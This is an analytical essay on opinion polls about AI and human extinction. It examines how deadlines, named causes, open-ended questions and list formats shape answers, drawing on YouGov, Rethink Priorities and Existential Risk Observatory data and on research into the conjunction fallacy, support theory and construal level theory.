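The remaining comparisons are between unrelated polls. In *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, Egan reported for CNN that 42% of chief executives surveyed at a Yale University event in June 2023 thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. In late 2024, 36% of US adults were concerned about AI ending the human race when the question had no time limit. On the face of it, the question with a deadline drew six points more agreement.

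The comparison fails because the Yale survey offered the dates as answer choices instead of including them in the question. According to Fortune (2023), 34% of the 119 executives chose ten years and 8% chose five. Futurism reports that the other 58% were "not worried", which seems to have been the answer for people who thought AI would never destroy humanity. An executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 2050 had no accurate answer to choose and may have picked ten years as the closest option. The 42% who chose five or ten years may therefore be closer to the share who thought AI could ever destroy humanity than to the share who thought it could do so by 2033.

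The executives were also judging AI's potential, and someone can believe AI has the potential to cause an outcome without thinking that outcome likely. They were guests at an invitation-only event, and the 8% amounts to nine or ten people. Because the survey didn't poll the public, it can't show how the public responds to a deadline.

More recently, DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) described research in which a third of people surveyed felt that the world would end in their lifetimes. A few months later, a smaller share of American voters, 27%, called extinction because of AI likely. The first question covered every cause, so someone who expects the Second Coming could agree with it without thinking about AI. Neither event contains the other, so the two results are consistent.

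Polls on AI therefore do not directly support the claim about near deadlines. A nearer deadline could still draw more agreement, because narrower events have drawn more agreement than wider ones when the question named a cause.

### Concern about a named cause

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it and 46% about AI causing it. YouGov attributed this pattern to the conjunction fallacy.

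The three-point gap for AI may be due to chance rather than psychology. YouGov gives a margin of error of about three points for the whole sample. Because the same people answered both questions, the margin for the gap depends on how many of them answered the two differently. Suppose that 15% were concerned about AI but not about extinction in general, and 12% the reverse. The standard error of the gap would then be about 1.6 points, so chance could produce a gap of three.

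The age groups also show little sign of a general tendency to worry more about extinction from AI than about extinction in general. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about extinction in general and 60% about extinction from AI. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures were 29% and 30%. Most of the gap must therefore come from people aged 30 to 64. When YouGov asked about AI again that November, concern had fallen to 43%, the same as for extinction in general in April.

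The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large to be due to chance, and the gap is even larger when all nine causes are counted. Of the respondents, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of the causes, but only 43% had said a few questions earlier that they were concerned about the human race ending. So at least 40% of the sample must have been concerned about a cause without having said they were concerned about the outcome.

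Question order may account for much of this. People answered the general question before they had seen any causes. Someone who rarely thinks about human extinction could say "not very concerned", then read about nuclear weapons and realise that the prospect did worry them. Asking the general question last for a random half of the sample would show how much the order matters.

The figure for AI was also 46% in YouGov's poll a few days earlier, which had no general question, so it doesn't seem to depend on asking the general question first. If skipping people who had called a cause impossible had any effect, it probably lowered the figures for specific causes and made the gap look smaller.

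### The same test with likelihood

The likelihood questions are a better test because the ordering rule applies to them. In the same poll, 70% said nuclear weapons were likely to wipe out humanity, while 51% said humanity was likely to end from any cause within 1,000 years. These answers are consistent only if many people expect the nuclear war to happen more than 1,000 years from now.

The million-year question nearly rules out that explanation. According to 98 Rock, 18% thought humans would still be here. If they were the people who called an end unlikely or impossible, at least 70% could have called it likely only if no more than 12% were unsure. When asked about the next millennium, 19% were unsure. If the same share were unsure about the next million years, 63% called an end likely, seven points fewer than the 70% for nuclear weapons alone.

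That would be an inversion within one sample, on a question about likelihood. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it depends on how one reads a single line from a radio station. The inversion would also involve the cause of extinction, with the longest time limit in the poll, so it would not show that a near deadline raises agreement.

The likelihood figures that 98 Rock lists for nine causes add up to 463%, so the average respondent called between four and five causes at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Because humanity can end only once, a person who took "likely" to mean an even chance or better could consistently say it of at most two separate causes, or perhaps three here, since world war and nuclear weapons overlap. Respondents must have used a much lower threshold, made many errors, or judged whether each cause was capable of ending humanity.

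### What the conjunction fallacy predicts

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often rate a detailed scenario as more likely than one of its parts. Two of their experiments involved forecasts, one with 245 students in Canada and the other with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person estimated the chance that an event would happen in 1983, or the chance that both the event and a possible cause of it would happen. The table gives geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

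| Event | Possible cause added | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Adding a cause to the description of an event cannot make it more probable, yet the estimates rose each time. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is if the cause occurs, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of both happening.

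Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The mention of Poland may have alerted one group to a possibility that the other hadn't considered, and each group could have answered sensibly given what it had in mind. But people can also judge the narrower event more probable when they compare both events themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack.

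The fallacy doesn't explain YouGov's concern figures very well. In problems about crimes, Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a motive tends to raise estimates when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people otherwise. Nuclear war probably occurs to most people when they think about human extinction, while AI would have been a less obvious cause in April 2023. That would suggest a larger effect for AI, but the gap was three points for AI and 23 for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may simply frighten people whatever they think about the chance of extinction.

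A deadline such as "in the next 10 years" names no cause, but it could still raise estimates if it made people think of a particular story that the undated question didn't suggest, such as current AI companies losing control of their systems. The forecasting experiments didn't test this, because both versions of each event had the same deadline.

Another experiment suggests that people rarely misjudge simple limits when they see them together. Tversky and Kahneman had 96 students rank the likelihood of possible results for a runner whose best mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. About three-quarters ranked a very fast second half combined with a mile under 4 minutes above at least one of those results alone, but nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes above a mile under 4:06. Two deadlines for the same event are nested in the same way, so the result fits the absence of inversions in surveys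 that ask about several periods.

People who see only one of the two questions may be more likely to give the narrower event a higher estimate. One group of 52 people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and a group of 53 estimated how many seven-letter words have "n" in the sixth position. The median estimate was 13.4 for the first category and 4.7 for the second, even though every word in the first also belongs to the second. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to call to mind. If extinction in the next decade is easier to imagine than extinction at no particular time, separate groups could agree more with the ten-year statement than with the open-ended one, and this inversion would disappear if each person saw both questions.

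### What support theory predicts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to its alternative B is

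P(A, B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

Unpacking a description, or listing its components, usually increases its support by reminding people of possibilities or making them more prominent. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes". Suppose that extinction from AI has a support of 1 and survival a support of 9, so that the judged probability of extinction is 1/10, or 10%. If a list of ways in which AI might kill everyone doubles the support for extinction, the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, even though the list describes the same event.

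The theory also predicts that separate estimates for the parts of an event will add up to more than the estimate for the whole. This could help explain why YouGov's respondents called so many causes likely.

A possible objection is that respondents take a detailed question as a hint that the researcher thinks the event likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The researchers clearly hadn't chosen the digit, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

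Pollsters can unpack time as well as causes. "At any time, whether in the next 10 years, later this century or after that" describes the same event as "ever", but support theory predicts that it will draw higher estimates. The prediction for "in the next 10 years" alone is less clear, because that is only one part of the list. Under support theory, a part can seem likelier than the whole when the whole isn't unpacked, but the theory doesn't predict that the part with the nearest date will seem likelier.

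Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found across six studies that describing an event in more detail can also make it seem less likely, especially when people already have the details readily in mind. They attribute this to the extra detail making the event more complicated to think about, which people take as a sign that it is unlikely. Listing well-known dangers in a poll might therefore raise estimates less after the AI news of 2026 than it would have in 2018, or even lower them. Constantinos Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that listing weak examples can lower estimates too.

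### What experiments on nearness predict

Psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events in concrete terms and distant ones in abstract terms. In one of their experiments, people described moving into a new apartment the next day as packing and carrying boxes, but moving in the next year as starting a new life.

Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, applied this idea to health risks. Students read that a hazard affected a significant number of people either "every day" or "every year", with no figures given. Both phrases describe a present risk, but "every day" should make it feel closer. In the first two studies, the students then estimated the risk from 0 to 100 for themselves and for the average undergraduate.

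| Hazard | Students | Own risk, day / year | Average undergraduate's risk, day / year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | 46 | 22 / 5 | 26 / 21 |
| Radiation from mobile phones | 64 | 68 / 26 | 72 / 45 |

Concern about mononucleosis was also higher with the daily wording, at 2.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8.

The estimate of the average undergraduate's risk may be the closer parallel to a poll on extinction, since extinction would affect everyone. The daily wording raised that estimate by only five points for mononucleosis. Much of its effect there was to stop students from thinking they were safer than other people, which nobody would be if humanity went extinct. But the effect was much larger for mobile phones, so the mononucleosis result doesn't rule out a similarly large effect for AI.

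A third study divided 153 students into eight groups to read about heart disease. Some read about what happened "every day" or "every year", and others about what would happen tomorrow or a year from now. Students who read about succumbing to the disease put their own lifetime risk at 56% with the daily wording, 42% with the yearly wording, 48% with tomorrow and 37% with a year from now. Among students who read about averting the disease, the nearer versions produced lower estimates. If the same is true of AI, asking how likely humanity is to survive the next 10 years might make people calmer.

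These experiments had few participants, and later results are mixed. Studies of healthy eating, smoking and viruses found that narrower time windows made risks seem greater. But when Bonner and Newell gave 48 people actual numbers in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, cancer seemed riskier when described as killing 36,500 people every year than when described as killing 100 every day. The larger number apparently mattered more than the shorter period. An extinction question contains no death toll, so it is more like the questions that Chandran and Menon asked.

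Unlike the wording in these experiments, a deadline also changes the event. The daily and yearly articles described the same hazard, while a 10-year limit excludes every later extinction. For people to give a higher probability for 10 years than for 50, nearness would have to raise their estimate by more than the limit lowers it. A constant risk that totals 50% over 50 years is 13% over 10, so nearness would have to raise the 10-year estimate almost fourfold just to match the 50-year one. Students' estimates of their own risk of mononucleosis differed by more than that, but the other differences in the table were much smaller.

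People can worry more about a near danger than about a likelier but distant one, so construal level theory makes a near-term inversion more plausible for a concern item than for a likelihood item. A near date could even make extinction seem less likely, because someone who thinks concretely about AI killing everyone by 2036 may notice practical obstacles that don't come to mind when they think about some distant future.

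### Explanations that need no error about probability

A date may make a question sound more serious because respondents may assume that a pollster who asks about the next 10 years chose that period for a reason, such as a warning from experts. The phone-number experiment shows that estimates can be inflated without such a hint, but it does not rule out that perceived hints also affect answers.

Respondents may also take an undated question to be about a remote or hypothetical future. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people thought a description more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher, perhaps because they understood "teacher" to exclude physical education. Similarly, someone may understand "Will AI end humanity?" to be about a time after everyone now alive has died. A person who thinks the danger will pass within a decade could then answer yes to the 10-year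 question and no to the undated one. Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most of the people who gave it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and not just misread the question. This person would not accept that, and YouGov's article gives no sign that anyone asked its respondents about it.

People may also call an event "likely" at a lower probability when the period is short. They can then call it likely within the short period but not within a longer one, even if they give the longer period at least as high a probability.

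If the two questions come from different polls, news in between may also have changed people's answers. Concern about AI ending humanity fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, so a question with a time limit asked at the start of that period would have had a large advantage over one without a time limit asked at the end.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

A pollster could distinguish between most of these explanations by randomly assigning people to one of four versions of the same question: "in the next 10 years", "by the year 2200", "at any time in the future, whether soon or far off", and no time limit. Half of each group would answer in words and half in percentages. Everyone would then say how concerned they were about the same event.

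| Explanation | What the results would show |
|---|---|
| The near future is easier to imagine | "In the next 10 years" beats the other three versions, by more on concern than on likelihood |
| A date makes the question sound serious | Both dated versions beat the one with no limit, but "at any time" does not |
| People take an undated question to be about the remote future | "At any time" beats the version with no limit and is at least level with "in the next 10 years" |
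| People lower their threshold for "likely" | The inversion appears in words but not in percentages |
| People ignore the period | All four versions draw about the same answers |
| News changed opinion between polls | There is no inversion, because everyone answers at the same time |

More than one explanation could be true, which would make these patterns less clear. Unpacking could also raise agreement with the "at any time" version, because it mentions both the near and the distant future. The pollster could separate unpacking from a misunderstanding of the undated question by asking people who saw no time limit what period they had in mind.

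The experiment would need a large sample, but polls that large have been done before. YouGov asked 20,810 adults its concern question on a single day in April 2023. Splitting that many people evenly among the eight combinations of wording and answer format would put about 2,600 in each group, which would give an 80% chance of detecting an inversion of about four points.

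## What people name and explain in their own words

Nearly all the questions about AI so far have linked it to human extinction, so respondents only had to react to an idea someone else supplied. A pollster can instead ask what might cause human extinction and count how many people mention AI unprompted. Asking people to explain an answer can also reveal what period they had in mind.

### Three causes, with nothing suggested

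The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation interested in public awareness of these risks, has asked Americans the same open question four times. Respondents are asked to list three events, starting with the most probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

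The Observatory recruits about 300 adults on Prolific each time, so 7% is about 21 people and 24% is about 72. The three-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance, but the 17-point rise over the whole series is about six standard errors, which is too large for chance to explain.

An answer counts if it mentions AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. This rule probably leaves out some people who meant AI when they wrote "technology", and may include some who wrote "computers" but meant hackers. The Observatory's author adds that some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously, and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. The rise is more trustworthy, because these problems presumably affected every survey.

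The Observatory calls people "aware" of the risk if they name AI and unaware if they don't. Readers objected that someone may know the arguments about AI and still think three other causes are more likely. They added that a place in the top three is a poor guide to probability, since one person may give their third cause a 20% chance while another gives theirs a one-in-a-million chance. The author accepted both points but doubted they mattered much, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction.

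A British survey by Rethink Priorities (2024) gives some reason to disagree. It also asked people to list three causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and the great majority filled all three spaces. People may give little thought to the third answer, but anyone who names three other causes has no space left for AI.

That survey ran from July 31 to August 2, 2024, and had 1,452 respondents. Rethink Priorities weighted their answers to match British adults by age, education, vote and other traits. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked them by hand.

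| Cause named | Share of British adults |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Cosmic events, such as asteroids | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

How researchers group answers affects the ranking. When Rethink Priorities combined nuclear weapons with war in general, 75% named one or the other, which put war ahead of climate change.

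The Observatory's 15% from April 2024 is six points above the British figure, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The gap may reflect differences between countries. In an early Observatory survey, about 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, compared with 7% of Americans. Weighting may also contribute, and Rethink Priorities presents its own weighting as an improvement on that of the earlier surveys.

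### Picking from a list

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons about causes of extinction, but it has them choose up to three from a list. The question has no time limit. The figures below come from YouGov (2023) and YouGov's earlier comparison of 2016 with 2022.

| Date | Robots or AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 38% | 31% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% | 42% |
| 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% |

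*Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) reports that YouGov asked British adults about extinction again on January 20–21, 2025. About two-thirds chose nuclear war, according to Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, but neither source gives a figure for AI. The later figures for AI from the same list come from Americans, 16% of whom chose it in August 2025. Six weeks later, YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) found 12%, in a survey that also asked about God, the Bible and the end of the world. The religious questions may have drawn attention away from AI, but chance could also explain the four-point fall, which is about the most it would usually produce after allowing for YouGov's weighting.

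These shares can change quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% within weeks, while YouGov found the shares for other causes effectively unchanged. That was possible because many people hadn't used all their choices. In January 2022 the shares for all the causes added up to 203%, or about two choices per person, so someone newly alarmed about nuclear war could often add it without dropping another cause.

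People can also choose a cause more often without thinking extinction more likely. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Britons choosing AI rose by ten points, but the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. Some of the people who added AI may have seen it as a somewhat more likely cause of an event they still thought very unlikely.

### What it takes for AI to be counted

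To name AI in the open question, respondents have to think of it themselves and then make it one of their three answers. With a list, they don't have to remember AI, but if they can choose only one cause, they have to pick AI over every other. In a likelihood question, they can call any number of causes likely.

These formats produced very different results in American polls from April 2023. Rethink Priorities found that 4% picked AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction, the Observatory found that 12% named it among three causes, and YouGov found that 44% called it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The samples differed, but that probably doesn't explain the gap between 4% and 44%.

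Comparing answers within the Rethink Priorities poll avoids that problem. AI came last of the five specific causes the poll offered, behind even pandemics at 8%. Yet an estimated 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 18% must have thought so without making AI their single choice.

In Britain, AI's share was higher when people chose from a list (17%) than when they answered an open question (9%). This is surprising because people gave more answers to the open question, which should have raised most shares, as it seems to have done for climate change. Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. Some people may not think of AI until they see it on the list, but then find it plausible. Others may think of it but fear looking silly if they say so, until they see it listed as an acceptable answer. The surveys were also a year apart,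 and only the open question had a time limit.

The limit on the number of answers can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI from YouGov's American list, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. The gap for AI could be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI in a single-choice question. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to name AI and were less likely than others to name climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests that leaving out climate change left them free to name a less obvious cause. When YouGov asked directly about concern in 2026, liberals were more concerned about AI ending humanity, the opposite of what a reader could easily conclude from the lists.

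Far more people express alarm when the question names AI and doesn't set it against other threats. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could "eventually" pose a threat to humanity. The figure is low again when the question names AI but leaves people to raise the danger themselves. YouGov reported in 2023 that when Britons thought about AI, only 17% thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs.

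### Why these questions can't isolate the time limit

Rethink Priorities varied the time limit in its April 2023 likelihood question, but none of the questions that ask people to name or pick causes varied it. Both open questions used 100 years, while YouGov's list and Rethink Priorities' single-choice question had no limit, so any effect of the time limit can't be separated from the effect of the question format.

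The 100-year limit may have had little influence on what people wrote. An asteroid strike that ends humanity is extremely improbable in any one century, so the limit should make people drop asteroids more readily than most other causes. Yet 25% of Britons named cosmic events in reply to Rethink Priorities' open question, compared with 20% who picked a meteor or asteroid from YouGov's 2023 list, which set no time limit. This is weak evidence, because Rethink Priorities also counted solar flares and its respondents gave more answers.

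Even a good experiment on the time limit would need a different interpretation here. Under the ordering rule, a shorter period cannot make extinction from AI more probable, but it can move AI up a ranking. Suppose that someone gives these probabilities of extinction from four causes:

| | Climate change | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 years | 10% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
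| Within 10 years | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

This person gives every cause a lower probability over 10 years than over 100. But if the question allows three causes, they name AI for 10 years and not for 100, because climate change works too slowly to be among their top three over 10 years. If a 10-year version of the open question drew more mentions of AI, that would therefore not be an inversion, and it would not require anyone to be inconsistent.

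### The periods people supply for themselves

Explanations in people's own words give more direct evidence about timing. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed, and 26% disagreed, with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. It then coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could have several themes.

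| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The 21.6% who brought up timing unprompted amount to about 74 people. The periods they mentioned varied widely. Some wrote only about the AI of 2023, and one allowed that it might become a concern "in a few years". Another thought any risk was "years, decades, if not a century off", and someone else ruled out an extinction-level threat "within the next century". One person recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later.

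At least some people therefore read an undated statement as being about the present or the near future. Adding "in the next 10 years" would change little for them. Others may think of a remote future, which is one possible reason why a near deadline might draw more agreement. The effects of these two groups on a poll's total could partly cancel out.

The comments can't show how common each kind of view is. The statement is about what should be a priority, which makes people think about urgency more than the question "Will AI end humanity?" would. It also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which invites comparisons with them, and many of the comments about other priorities made that comparison. More than a third of the people who said AI was not yet a threat also said other priorities mattered more. Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so there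 is no count of the time periods they had in mind.

Some of the 23.4% who rejected extinction still saw AI as dangerous, including one who was more afraid of governments using it against their own people. Someone with that view might disagree that AI will cause extinction but agree that it will cause great harm. Rethink Priorities therefore suggests that messages about extinction may sound less plausible than messages about severe harm, though it did not test this.

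The researchers warn that people may not know why they hold a view, so the reasons they give could be rationalisations. A person who dislikes alarmist headlines might write that AI is "not there yet" because it sounds reasonable, and might still disagree if someone proved that it was. The sample was also young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population. Age seemed to matter, since 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The comments are good evidence that people supply very different periods, but they can't provide a reliable estimate of how many Americans supply each one.

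### Likely, but not a priority

In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters called extinction because of AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters called extinction likely but left AI off their list, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. Only about 2% of voters both called extinction likely and listed AI. About 4% listed AI without calling extinction likely, perhaps because they were worried about jobs or their children's schooling.

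Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger feels theoretical to people who don't yet see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. The jump in British answers about nuclear war after the invasion of Ukraine also shows how quickly a distant danger can become vivid. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people's everyday worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do more harm than good overall than with expecting extinction. The researchers suggested that people find job loss easier to picture than the end of humanity, and may feel more able to do something about it.

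Many of the voters who said "likely" may not hold much of a belief at all. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on this unfamiliar subject may elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. The Observatory also asked its participants for a probability of extinction, and many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even though they showed no sign of seeing AI as a threat. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, said of views on AI that "nothing is stable or stagnant" while the public is still forming them.

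The low ranking is weak evidence for either explanation. Voters can name only two issues, and they may leave out a danger they believe in because they think politicians can't do anything about it. It would help to know how many people who consider nuclear war a likely cause of extinction list it as a top issue. If hardly any do, readers can infer little from the AI result about how firmly people believe in that danger in particular.

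A question about top issues is implicitly about the present, while Jain reports no time limit for the extinction question. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 2090 has a reason to put the cost of living first. A pollster could ask the same voters how likely extinction from AI is within 10 years, and compare the priorities of voters who call it likely with those of voters who call it likely only later. If AI ranks low because extinction seems far off, the people who expect it soon should put AI among their top issues much more often. If they don't, it becomes more plausible that many of them never really believed extinction was likely.
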